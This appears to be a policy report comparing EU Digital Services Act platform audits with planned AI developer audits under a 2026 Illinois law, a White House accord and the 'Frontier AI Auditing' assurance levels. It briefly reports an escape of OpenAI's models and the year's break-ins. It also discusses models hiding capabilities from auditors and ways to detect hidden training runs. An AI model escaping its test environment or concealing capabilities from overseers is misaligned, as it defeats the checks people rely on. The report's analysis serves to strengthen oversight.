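The first audit reports, on 19 services, came out in late 2024. They ran to almost 3,000 pages, according to Deloitte's *Spotlight on the year 1 DSA audit outcomes*. Three of the Big Four accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, wrote 17 of them. EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. Two smaller firms wrote the other two reports, FTI on X and Holistic AI on Wikipedia. Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act’s first risk assessments* notes that many of the auditors already had relationships with the platforms. EY's certification arm, for instance, had already certified YouTube's owner, Google.

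KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first round with the second, which came out in late 2025:

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Services audited | 19 | 23 |
| Positive conclusions | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative conclusions | 11% | 6% |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 16 | 19 |

The overall opinions are almost useless for comparing platforms, because a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. A platform with 75 duties, each with an independent 6% chance of a negative conclusion, has about a 1% chance of avoiding a negative overall opinion.

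The fall in negative conclusions is also less encouraging than it looks, because these percentages leave out every duty on which the auditor reached no conclusion. A platform's figures therefore improve when a duty moves from "negative" to "no conclusion", as happened with X on systemic risk. The second round also included four new services, so the two rounds do not cover the same set of services.

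Results differed greatly between duties. These are the second-round figures for four of them:

| Duty | Positive | With comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people promptly what happened to content they reported, and how to appeal | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce systemic risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Keep the documents behind the risk assessment | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |

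Platforms did worse in audits on answering complaints than on managing risks to elections, more likely because failures in handling complaints are easier to prove than because platforms are worse at it, though they may be. An auditor can easily show that a notice was late or lacked information about appeals, but there is no settled standard for an adequate assessment of election risk. For the vaguer duties, auditors mostly chose the middle of the three possible opinions, "positive with comments".

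A third round followed in late 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe the documents as legalistic, long and hard to understand. Their publication has built a library where people can search all the reports with an AI assistant. This should make it easier to spot auditors who reuse wording across clients than it is with SOC 2 reports.

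### What the auditors of X and TikTok had flagged

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a platform had broken the Act. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) summarises two of the breaches. X sold the blue checkmark, which deceived users and exposed them to scams, and its public repository of advertisements was not transparent or reliable enough for researchers to use. The third breach concerned researchers' access to public data.

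Two firms had audited X by then. FTI finished its audit in August 2024, six weeks after the Commission provisionally found against X on all three points. BDO replaced FTI for the second round and published its findings in *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025).

| Failing | FTI, 2024 | BDO, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive checkmark | Controls against deceptive design insufficient, but the summary of this finding does not mention the checkmark | No conclusion |
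| Advertising repository | Compliant, but impractical to use | No conclusion |
| Researchers' access to public data | No failing in the summary of findings | No conclusion |

According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), a user could search the advertisement repository for only one advertiser in one country at a time. The results arrived after about 200 seconds as a spreadsheet that did not include the content of the advertisements. The Commission's staff found a way to get the results in 15 seconds. A researcher drew 250 advertisements at random from those shown to a group of French users and found only 58% of them in the repository.

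The Act also requires the repository to have an API, so that other software can query it. FTI went beyond documents and ran an outcome test by trying the API, which returned an error message. It recorded the failure but still concluded that X complied. X later cited that conclusion in its defence. The Commission replied that it did not have to accept an audit "at face-value", and used FTI's failed test as evidence against X.

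TikTok's repository provides a second comparison. The Commission was already investigating it when KPMG carried out the first audit, so KPMG reached no conclusion on the main duty. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, an article by KPMG staff in Compact, reports that TikTok later avoided a fine by making binding commitments, including a public repository with more detailed information. No audit was available to compare for Temu, an online marketplace that had not published a report by December 2025. The Commission has preliminarily found that Temu did too little about illegal products, according to its *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*.

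Auditors had clearly identified none of the four failings at X and TikTok, and had come close to identifying one. This small sample probably understates how well auditors perform, because a problem that an auditor finds and the platform then fixes never reaches enforcement. For example, negative conclusions on whether platforms properly explain their decisions to remove content fell from 26% to 5% between audit rounds, and some of that drop may be real improvement.

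### Refusing to conclude

In its audit of X, BDO reached no conclusion on ten duties because the Commission was investigating X's compliance with them. BDO was following guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. In the first round of audits, EY had left out 14 provisions for Facebook and KPMG had left out six for TikTok for the same reason.

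The auditors argue that the Commission may hold important evidence they have not seen. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, finds no basis for this in Article 37 and notes that EY itself reported that Facebook had cooperated fully. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, suspects that auditors fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

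The argument has some force for positive conclusions, since unseen evidence could show that a platform broke the rules. It is much weaker for negative conclusions, because an auditor who has seen a control fail does not need the Commission's evidence, and the platform has every reason to hand over anything that would excuse the failure. FTI did reach conclusions on duties under investigation. It was the only first-round auditor to give negative conclusions on systemic risk, partly because X had not properly assessed how its recommender systems (the algorithms that choose what users see) might contribute to that risk.

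X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's investigation as one reason. It then hired BDO, which could be expected to withhold its opinion. Albert concedes that the Act does not require a platform to keep its auditor, and that other EU rules require companies to change auditors periodically. But of the 19 services audited in both rounds, only X and AliExpress changed auditors.

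BDO reached no negative conclusion on any individual duty. Its overall opinion of X was negative only because of the ten duties it could not assess. For another 14 duties, X reported that nothing had happened to trigger them, so BDO looked only at how X had designed its processes. BDO therefore tested whether X's processes worked in practice for only 51 of 75 duties. One of the 14 duties X said were not triggered is the duty to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. It would be surprising if a platform of X's size had no such users in ten months, although that depends on how X defines "frequently".

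### Whose benchmarks

Many of the Act's duties use words such as "timely" that someone has to define. EY's contract with Meta barred EY from interpreting the law, and EY's report left the definition of ambiguous terms to Meta. BDO likewise made X responsible for interpretations and benchmarks. Facebook defined a timely answer to a complaint as one given within 72 hours. It also decided that a user "frequently" posts illegal content after seven violations in a year, which leads to a 24-hour block in the country concerned. Holznagel considers this threshold lenient and found no case where EY called one of Meta's definitions insufficient.

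The auditors have a partial defence, because the 2024 regulation requires them to define their criteria using information from the platform, including its benchmarks. Some confusion was also to be expected at first. While the rules were in draft, Forvis Mazars, another audit firm, told the Commission that auditors and platforms would share an understanding of the criteria only by the second round. But the regulation also allows auditors to comment on a platform's benchmarks, so they can use a company's definition and still object to it. An auditor who never objects is checking whether the platform follows its own reading of the law, which is closer to a compliance review of an AI safety framework than to what Article 37 requires.

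### Documents, tests and systemic risk

Critics also say that auditors rely too much on platforms' own documents and statements. Zornetta examined all 19 first-round audits in *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) and found significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency data. Holznagel found little sign of ambitious testing, such as sending a platform large numbers of complaints and timing the replies. The regulation requires tests only when the auditor still has reasonable doubts after other checks, so an auditor who is easily satisfied can skip the tests.

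This criticism applies to some audits more than others. KPMG reports that Booking.com's auditor mainly used substantive testing, which examines actual cases and data instead of relying on the company's controls. Zalando's auditor never found the company's controls sufficient on their own to support an opinion. Reports often don't explain how the auditor tested each duty, so readers can't always tell a thorough audit from a superficial one.

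First-round auditors mostly checked procedure when they examined systemic risk. They confirmed that a risk assessment existed, that the platform had matched each risk to a measure, and that the paperwork complied with the Act. For YouTube, EY inspected the criteria Google used to score each risk, but its report does not show whether EY questioned them. The Act also requires a new assessment before a platform launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on risk. Auditors of at least three services recommended clearer internal policies on when a new assessment is needed, but did not say whether a particular launch should have had one.

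In its report on YouTube, EY declined to give any assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG and Deloitte used similar language in their reports on TikTok and LinkedIn. Recommender systems are probably the main source of systemic risk on a video platform, so this exclusion is a large gap in the audit.

KPMG replies that Articles 34 and 35 are broad and subjective and that auditors need more guidance. That is fair, and even FTI's more critical audit relied largely on gaps in X's procedures. The auditors may also lack expertise. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* notes that most of the firms come from financial and sustainability auditing, which does not necessarily prepare them to judge how a platform works. But the auditors accepted the job, and the Act requires them to be able to audit algorithms.

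### What carries over to AI

The DSA record is good evidence that making audits compulsory and public does not by itself make them deep. The larger concern is that auditors found hundreds of pages of procedural faults but seldom judged whether a platform's measures reduced the risk. If the audits of AI developers that Illinois will require from 2028 follow the same pattern, auditors will readily catch a late report but hesitate to call a safeguard "inadequate". The second-round figures also support if-then commitments, since auditors were much more willing to fail a platform on a specific duty than on a general one.

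AI auditors may have fewer independent standards to audit against than DSA auditors, because the DSA sets duties that the platforms did not write. An auditor who adopts an AI developer's benchmarks as well as its framework would have almost no outside standard.

The people who corrected the platform audits will find AI developers harder to check. The Commission ran its own tests on X's repository, and the French study needed only the advertisements that 151 users had seen. No outsider can run such checks on an unreleased model or a developer's test environment. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, far more than California can fine an AI developer. Because outside checks and penalties are weaker for AI developers, more depends on their auditors.

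OpenAI will probably be audited under the DSA before Illinois requires an audit. The DSA's special duties begin four months after the Commission notifies a company of its designation, and services designated in 2024 had their first audits in 2025. A first report on ChatGPT is therefore likely in late 2027. It will cover matters such as illegal content and the protection of children, but probably not the security of model weights or the isolation of models under test.

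## The audits required by Illinois and promised to the White House

From 2028 Illinois will require yearly audits of the largest AI developers, and six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors by the end of 2026. The Illinois requirement comes from the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. The six companies made their promise in a two-page voluntary agreement in September. The Illinois law carries penalties, but it mostly limits auditors to checking whether a developer follows its own rules. The White House agreement calls for auditors to judge whether safeguards work, which is the more useful question, but a company faces no penalty if it hires a poor auditor or none at all.

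### What the Illinois auditor examines

The Act covers much the same companies as California's SB 53 and closely follows its list of topics for a safety framework. Its main addition is the yearly audit. The Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

A large developer must "annually retain a third party" to audit it from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first meets the size thresholds if that is later. The Act doesn't set a deadline for completing the audit or specify the period it must cover. A developer could hire its first auditor in December 2028 and receive the report well into 2029. It could also commission an audit covering a single week, whereas a SOC 2 Type II report covers several months. The Illinois duty to follow a framework starts on the same day as the audit duty, so an auditor who begins early in 2028 will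 have little evidence of how the developer followed its framework under Illinois law, but could examine how it behaved under California's law.

The audit covers Section 10 of the Act, which requires developers to publish and follow a framework, review it every year, publish a report with each new model, send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, and avoid misleading statements. It does not cover the duty to report serious incidents, which is in Section 15, or the protections for whistleblowers, which are in Section 20. An auditor therefore would not have to decide whether a developer should have told the state about an event like the escape of OpenAI's models in July.

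### Compliance or adequacy

The Act calls for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section", and those requirements let the developer set its own thresholds and safeguards. The auditor should therefore pass a developer that follows its framework, even if she considers a threshold reckless.

Two clauses allow the auditor some judgement of adequacy. One bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and because it is part of Section 10, the auditor has to check compliance with it. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic listed its classifiers among its current protections while they were turned off for contractors. To clear such a statement, an auditor would have to find out whether it was true, not just confirm that the company had published it. The Act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so an honest mistake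 might still pass.

The other clause requires "a detailed assessment of the large frontier developer's internal controls". When accountants assess internal controls, they judge both whether the design would prevent or catch an error and whether staff carry the controls out. On that reading, an auditor could object if one executive both chose the safety tests and approved the results, even if the framework allowed it. But the only example in the clause is whether the developer has appointed senior people to implement its framework and given them enough power. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) sorts the risks that auditors might examine into the three levels of the model (such as whether safeguards added after training work), the systems around it (such as protection of the weights) and governance (such as board oversight). The Act's example belongs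 to governance, so an auditor could write at length about reporting lines and say almost nothing about whether anyone can steal the weights.

In its blueprint for federal law, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) proposes a way round this limit. The government would set minimum standards for an adequate framework, and independent reviewers would check compliance with those standards rather than with a text the developer wrote. Illinois requires independent review but has not set minimum standards for the frameworks.

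### "Substantially complied"

The auditor must state whether the developer "has substantially complied", and must list any "material deviations" with an explanation and recommendations. The Act defines neither phrase. Lawyers usually take substantial compliance to mean meeting the essential requirements despite minor faults.

This avoids the problem with the EU's platform audits, where a single failed duty makes the overall opinion negative, but it allows a favourable verdict despite a serious failure. A developer that keeps 49 of the 50 commitments in its framework has kept 98% of them, but the broken one might be the promise to delay a release until testers have finished. The auditor has to decide how much that commitment counts, and the developer, as the auditor's client, has an interest in the answer. The separate list of deviations gives readers some protection, since the broken promise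 should appear there even if the verdict is favourable.

Illinois auditors need not report small deviations. Anthropic judged that each of the four lapses it disclosed in 2024 posed minimal risk, and an Illinois auditor who agreed could leave out all four. An ISO 27001 auditor would record them as minor nonconformities and expect a plan for fixing each one. Recording minor lapses is useful because several in the same process can show that the process is failing.

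The Illinois Act also doesn't require the developer to respond to the auditor's recommendations. A platform audited under the Digital Services Act must adopt a plan within a month or explain its refusal. A developer in Illinois that ignores a finding risks a penalty if it is still breaking its framework, but it can also end the violation by changing the framework and publishing a justification.

An auditor may have to decide which document to audit. The Act defines a framework much as California's law does, so it is again unclear whether OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework counts. If the auditor looks only at the document OpenAI wrote for regulators, the audit will not cover the rule disputed over GPT-5.3-Codex or the promise to halt development.

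### The depth that the wording demands

The Act requires a developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, so the auditor must check that staff followed it as well as that it exists. This requires records of evaluations, approvals and release dates.

The Act's wording permits outcome tests but seldom requires them. The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. "Materials" might include a live model or a test environment, but the rest of the clause is about reading, and lets the developer limit note-taking and copying and require the auditor to review materials on the developer's premises. The Act does not mention interviews with staff or access to systems. An auditor who wanted to send prohibited requests to a model would have to argue that she could not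 verify compliance any other way.

An auditor would sometimes be right to ask for a test. If a framework promises that classifiers screen all traffic, a configuration file or log may be out of date or incomplete, and sending a test request would settle in seconds whether the classifiers are working as promised. How deep the audit must go therefore depends partly on how specific the framework is. A developer that promises "appropriate" monitoring gives the auditor much less reason to ask for a test.

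The report must describe the audit's methodology and "the nature of the information reviewed". This may be the most useful of the publication rules, because it lets readers see whether the auditor tested anything. Many of the platform audits left that unclear.

### Auditing standards that do not exist yet

Auditors must work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In the United States, "generally accepted auditing standards" are accountants' rules for auditing financial statements. They require an auditor to be independent, plan the work, gather enough evidence and document it. They also depend on accounting rules, written by someone else, for judging the accounts, and AI safety has no equivalent of these.

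When accountants report on something other than accounts, as in a SOC 2 report, they use different standards, called attestation standards, which require the criteria to be relevant, objective, measurable and complete. If Illinois auditors applied that test strictly, they would have trouble with many safety frameworks, because two competent people could easily disagree about whether a safeguard was "appropriate". An accountant might refuse to give an opinion until the developer supplied something more exact, which would be a good result. But the Act does not restrict the work to accountants, and a firm from another profession could choose a less strict standard.

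*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes four grades of confidence called AI Assurance Levels, says that even the best outside assessments of AI lack features that are standard in older industries. For example, independent auditors in those industries draw extensively on non-public information. The Act should help AI auditors do the same by giving them unredacted documents.

The security rules could, however, conflict with ordinary auditing standards. Accountants must keep enough documentation for an experienced colleague to understand what they did and why. If a developer forbids its auditor to copy or retain anything, no one can properly check the audit later. The AICPA's new checks for copied SOC 2 work depend on this documentation.

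The first auditors and their clients may write the standards themselves, much as the audit firms' coalition wrote guidance for the EU's platform audits. In the White House agreement, the AI companies committed to meeting regularly to set safety standards and best practices. An Illinois auditor looking for accepted "best practices" in 2028 could find that the companies she audits wrote most of them.

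### Who may do the audit

An auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Read literally, this requirement concerns the firm's history, so a large accounting firm that once hired two such specialists for another client might qualify even if neither works on the audit. But the report must name everyone involved, so outsiders can look them up.

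No public body licenses these auditors, keeps a list of them or approves a developer's choice. Illinois has no counterpart to the bodies that accredit ISO 27001 certifiers or to the FTC's power to reject Equifax's assessor. The developer alone decides whether a firm is competent, though the Attorney General could later argue that the audit did not meet the Act's requirements.

The Act forbids the auditor and the developer from having "a financial interest" in each other. That clearly excludes an auditor who owns shares in the developer, but it is less clear whether a consulting contract counts. Unlike ISO's and the EU's rules, the Act has no separate ban on selling the client related services, and it does not limit how many years one firm can audit the same developer. The Act requires the auditor to disclose conflicts of interest and how it manages them, which implies that some conflicts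 are acceptable.

The developer pays the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the audit's results. The developer can still reward a lenient auditor by hiring the same firm the next year.

### Publication and penalties

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions itself, and may remove what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Where it can do so safely, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why. It must keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterward.

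State officials can ask for access to the report, but the Act lets the developer redact that version too. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some of them, perhaps during a lawsuit. A regulator that routinely sees only what the public sees will find it hard to tell whether a redaction is necessary or just convenient for the developer.

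Under the Illinois law, penalties depend on severity and can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can sue. Violations include failing to get the audit, failing to publish a required document, making a misleading statement and failing to follow the framework. A bad audit result is not itself a violation, though it could give the Attorney General most of the evidence for one.

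For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.03% of that revenue. If a thorough audit cost more than $1 million, the developer could save money by skipping the first one and paying the penalty, but it probably wouldn't, because people would notice the missing report. A cheap, shallow audit is more likely, since it avoids both the penalty and the embarrassment. The Act has no penalty for an auditor who does careless work, although the lead auditor must sign the report and certify the results, and an accountant who falsely certified them could face professional discipline.

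### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) The September reports call Musk's company xAI, and the December ones call it SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of controls and audits. None of them had a deadline until the companies met with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. The dates below come from the White House statement, as reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

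| Commitment of September | Date fixed in December |
|---|---|
| Controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and keep models from getting into other systems in unintended ways | Publish a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and problems get fixed | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
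| An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the work |
| An independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The third commitment goes further than the Illinois Act. An auditor who has to assess whether controls are working must look beyond the developer's records, because a control can run as planned and still fail. The first commitment also gives the auditor something specific to test. After the year's break-ins, she could place a model in a test environment and check whether it can reach the internet.

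But the companies are to hire auditors a month before their minimum standards are due. An auditor hired in December could advise a company on its standards and later judge the company by them. The standards are also internal, so each company can set its own minimum.

There is no public penalty for breaking these promises. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no way of enforcing it. Trump also told reporters that it was very hard for an outsider to get into such complex models, though the accord depends on outsiders doing so. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the accord as a start.

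State law may give the promises some indirect force. The Illinois Act bans misleading statements about the management of catastrophic risk and sets no later start date for that ban, so it should apply from 1 January 2027, when the Act takes effect. If a company advertised its auditor as "independent" when the auditor had designed the company's controls, the Attorney General could argue that the claim was misleading. The accord can't replace the Illinois audit, though, because it is voluntary. The Act lets a developer comply instead through federal laws, regulations or guidance documents chosen by the state, but the state may choose only those that require equivalent independent audits.

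None of the six companies appears to have announced its auditor by early December. Since the September text allows an "auditor or evaluator", a company might count work it already commissions. METR's reviews for Anthropic are an obvious candidate, although METR has mostly judged the company's risk assessments and has not tested every control.

### The objection from Schellman

In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026), chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, objects that the accord requires independent assessments without defining who may carry them out, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. In one of Desai's examples, an auditor tests only the narrow scope it agreed to and issues a favourable report, which customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Customers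 can misread an ISO 27001 certificate in much the same way.

Schellman sells accredited AI audits, as the article discloses, and it issued Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Rules that favoured accredited firms would bring it business and keep out some competitors, including research organisations such as METR. Desai's argument is still sound, because anyone can check the text of the accord for a definition. The commercial interest matters more for Desai's proposed remedy, which is minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent checks on auditors' work, with accreditation "where appropriate". Accreditation shows that a firm follows the rules for audits, not that its staff can tell whether a model is hiding what it can do. Desai accepts that neither technical evaluators nor professional auditors are automatically qualified for every part of the job.

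One of Desai's examples of progress is a joint product from the AICPA and a certifier called AIUC. It combines a SOC 2 examination with technical tests of AI agents, which AIUC repeats every quarter. Quarterly testing suits systems that change every few months better than a yearly audit does. However, the product is for companies that sell or use agents and was not designed for catastrophic risk.

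The Illinois Act meets some of Desai's demands with rules on competence, conflicts of interest and disclosure of methods, but it does not provide for anyone to check the auditors' work. Under both the Act and the accord, the audited company still chooses and pays its auditor.

### What happened when Gujarat changed who pays

Unusually good evidence on that arrangement comes from outside AI. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report a two-year experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state already required yearly audits of factories with a high potential to pollute, and each factory hired and paid its own auditor. Working with the state's pollution regulator, the researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to a new system and left the rest under the existing one.

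| | Old system | New system | Illinois Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | Random assignment | The developer |
| Who pays | The factory | A central fund, at a fixed rate | The developer, with no link between fee and result |
| Are findings rechecked? | No | Yes, a random sample | No |
| Is accuracy rewarded? | No | Yes, in the second year | No |

For the rechecks, a separate technical team returned to some of the factories and measured the same pollutants again. This also let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with the actual emissions from the chimneys.

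Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the true figure was 59%. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Out of 100 factories, auditors would have cleared 93, and at least 52 of those would have been breaking the rule. A clean report gave the regulator almost no information, because a factory with one had at least a 56% chance of being over the limit, compared with 59% for a factory picked at random.

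Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come merely from hiring better auditors. In response, the factories cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

The Illinois rule on fees would probably have done little in Gujarat. Auditors there could expect to lose a client if they reported a violation, so factories did not need a contract that tied payment to a clean result. AI developers will have the same power over their auditors, and possibly more, because an audit firm can find another factory much more easily than another frontier AI developer.

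The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and rechecks together, so the experiment doesn't show which change mattered most. Adopting only one might achieve much less. The rechecks may have been essential, since an auditor who was guaranteed a fee and didn't expect to be caught could have saved effort by inventing the readings.

Pollution is also much easier to audit than AI safety. A particulate reading has a unit and a legal limit, and a second team can repeat it. A second team could also recheck an AI auditor's finding that "the classifiers were on for every group of users", but would find it much harder to recheck that "the developer substantially complied". The auditors in Gujarat often reported false numbers, whereas the platform audits in Europe suggest that AI auditors are more likely to report findings that are true but trivial. Paying AI auditors differently would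 remove a reason to avoid awkward questions, but they would still need the skill to ask good ones.

Random assignment would be harder with a handful of developers and few competent auditors. Developers would also object, with some justification, to giving an unfamiliar auditor access to their most sensitive systems. The state could let each developer reject a firm on stated security grounds and then draw another name.

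Central payment would be much simpler to arrange. Illinois already requires large developers to pay the state's emergency management agency their share of the cost of running the Act. The agency could collect audit fees the same way and hire the auditors itself, but legislators would have to amend the Act, which now requires developers to hire them.

Honest reports helped in Gujarat partly because the regulator could close factories. Under the Illinois Act, an honest report could lead at most to a civil penalty of $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation.

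## What an auditor of an AI developer could test beyond documents

Illinois has made audits of AI developers compulsory but has not settled how deep they must go. The most detailed proposal on depth is *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage of the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute published in January 2026 with 47 co-authors. It grades audits by how much the auditor must take on trust. Several co-authors work for organisations that assess or certify AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), so they stand to gain from demand for deeper audits. But the paper openly acknowledges that there is much auditors cannot yet do.

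### The four AI Assurance Levels

The grades are called AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. The costs below are the proposal's own loose estimates.

| Level | Length and access | What the auditor takes on trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one model through an API, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells her | $300,000 to $600,000 |
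| AAL-2, moderate | Months; samples of logs, computing records, decision records, interviews across departments | That the areas she sampled are typical, and that nobody is actively deceiving her | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; every model, including its weights, and any system or decision | That the monitoring tools work, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
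| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; checks on the chips themselves, surprise inspections, several independent teams | That nobody has a method of evasion unknown to the people who designed the checks | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 auditor can find that a model gives dangerous help in standard tests, or that a safeguard fails in some basic way. But she accepts the company's description of its practice, so she can't find a gap between its documents and what it does. An audit at this level would therefore not establish whether a developer follows its framework, which is what Illinois requires an audit to do.

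Testing beyond documents takes at least AAL-2. At that level, the auditor re-runs a sample of the company's own evaluations, reads release checklists and escalation logs, and asks staff how they make decisions in practice. She also checks that the model she tested is the one customers use. She would probably catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but could miss a training run that the company hid. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. If its estimate is right, an AAL-2 audit costs at least as much as the maximum Illinois penalty for a first violation.

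The levels combine time, access and trust, which don't always increase together. An auditor with one afternoon and permission to run one live test may learn more about a safeguard than another who spends two months reading about it.

### Why the upper two levels are out of reach

In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* described AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible. According to the paper, heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 possible in late 2027.

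The hardest problem for an auditor who has to rule out deception is knowing that she has seen everything that matters, because it can include acts as small as switching off a safety feature or carrying a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. One partial remedy is compute accounting, in which the auditor compares the computing the company's chips could have done with the computing its declared jobs used. Suppose the chips can perform 10²⁷ operations a month and the declared jobs account for 97% of them. A hidden training run could then have used at most 3 × 10²⁵ operations that month, less than a third of the 10²⁶ at which California's law starts to apply. But a hidden run that used the unaccounted 3% for four months could pass that threshold.

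Secrecy is another obstacle, as it is in arms control, because the information that would convince an outsider is often what the company most needs to protect. Zero-knowledge proofs could let a company prove a statement about private data without revealing the data, but they still need far too much computing to use at scale. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried running evaluations on protected hardware so that neither side sees the other's secrets. So far they have done this only with small systems that no customer relies on.

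The upper levels also require continuous monitoring, since a company can change a system after the auditor leaves. One low-tech method is to place auditors inside the company with an employee's access, as American regulators do at the largest banks and at nuclear power plants. Anthropic's embedded evaluators are an early example, but AAL-3 also requires funding from someone other than the audited company.

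### What an auditor could ask to see

Researchers classify access to a model as black-box, grey-box or white-box. With black-box access, an auditor sends questions and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds some of the model's workings, such as its chain of thought, and white-box access adds the weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds a fourth category, "outside-the-box", for everything around the model, such as training data, source code, logs and internal documents. An auditor mostly needs this fourth category to check whether a company follows its own rules.

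Machines produce system logs and computing records as they work, whether or not anyone is preparing for an audit. An auditor can check a developer's documents against these records, just as she could check a list of laptops against purchase invoices to see if it was invented. Decision threads (approval emails, request tickets, arguments about whether to escalate a problem) show who objected and in what order things happened, details that a final memo usually leaves out. In an interview, an auditor can ask about habits that nobody wrote down. In a walkthrough, she follows one piece of work from start to finish and notes each step and who is responsible for it.

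The auditor also needs several variants of a model, including the version customers use, to see how the safeguards behave, and one with most safeguards removed, to see what the model could do if they failed.

An auditor who tests only the best-known version may correctly find that the main product is safe but miss a riskier system elsewhere in the company, a problem the proposal calls "portfolio blindness". Anthropic's missing classifiers are an example. They were off only for contractors, so an auditor with an ordinary customer's account would have found them working. To find the gap, she would have needed a list of every group of users and an account in each.

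### Turning a framework into controls

Most safety frameworks are too general to test sentence by sentence. Homewood and colleagues describe three ways a reviewer can handle this. She can grade each commitment as written, which takes little work but leaves a lot to interpretation. She can test specific controls that the company, or a firm it hires, has derived from the commitments. Or she can rate how mature the company's processes are, from 1 ("reactive") to 5 ("optimized").

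The worked example of the second method starts from the objective that a safety case should stay accurate after a model's release. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. Five controls support the objective: two employees monitor the safety case, the on-call engineer has a protocol for escalating incidents, product managers have a system for sorting user feedback, someone reviews the threats every quarter, and the team meets after each release. A reviewer answers yes or no for each control.

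This is much easier to check than the original objective. But a company could pass all five controls with a badly outdated safety case, since none of them requires anyone to compare the document with the model. A sixth control could fix this, for example by having someone outside the team re-test three claims in the safety case against the current model each quarter.

The maturity scale has a similar weakness. Its example is a commitment to forecast when models will reach dangerous capabilities. Companies that use such scales often aim for level 3, at which forecasts are regular and managers use them. Only level 4 requires tracking whether the forecasts were accurate, so a company could reach level 3 even if its forecasts were always wrong.

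### Five claims at three depths

Some claims by AI developers are specific enough to test now. For five of them, the table shows what an auditor could check in documents and records, and what she would need for a live test.

| Claim | Existence check | Operation check | Access for an outcome test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model output stops within 35 seconds of a halt order (OpenAI) | Read the design, and find out who may order a halt | Compare the times of past orders with the times of last output | Running jobs, an independent list of jobs, and the logs of the machines running the model |
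| No use of a new model for capabilities research for 14 days (Anthropic) | Find a written rule that defines the start date and the forbidden uses | Compare the date the model became available with each team's first use | A researcher's account and complete usage logs |
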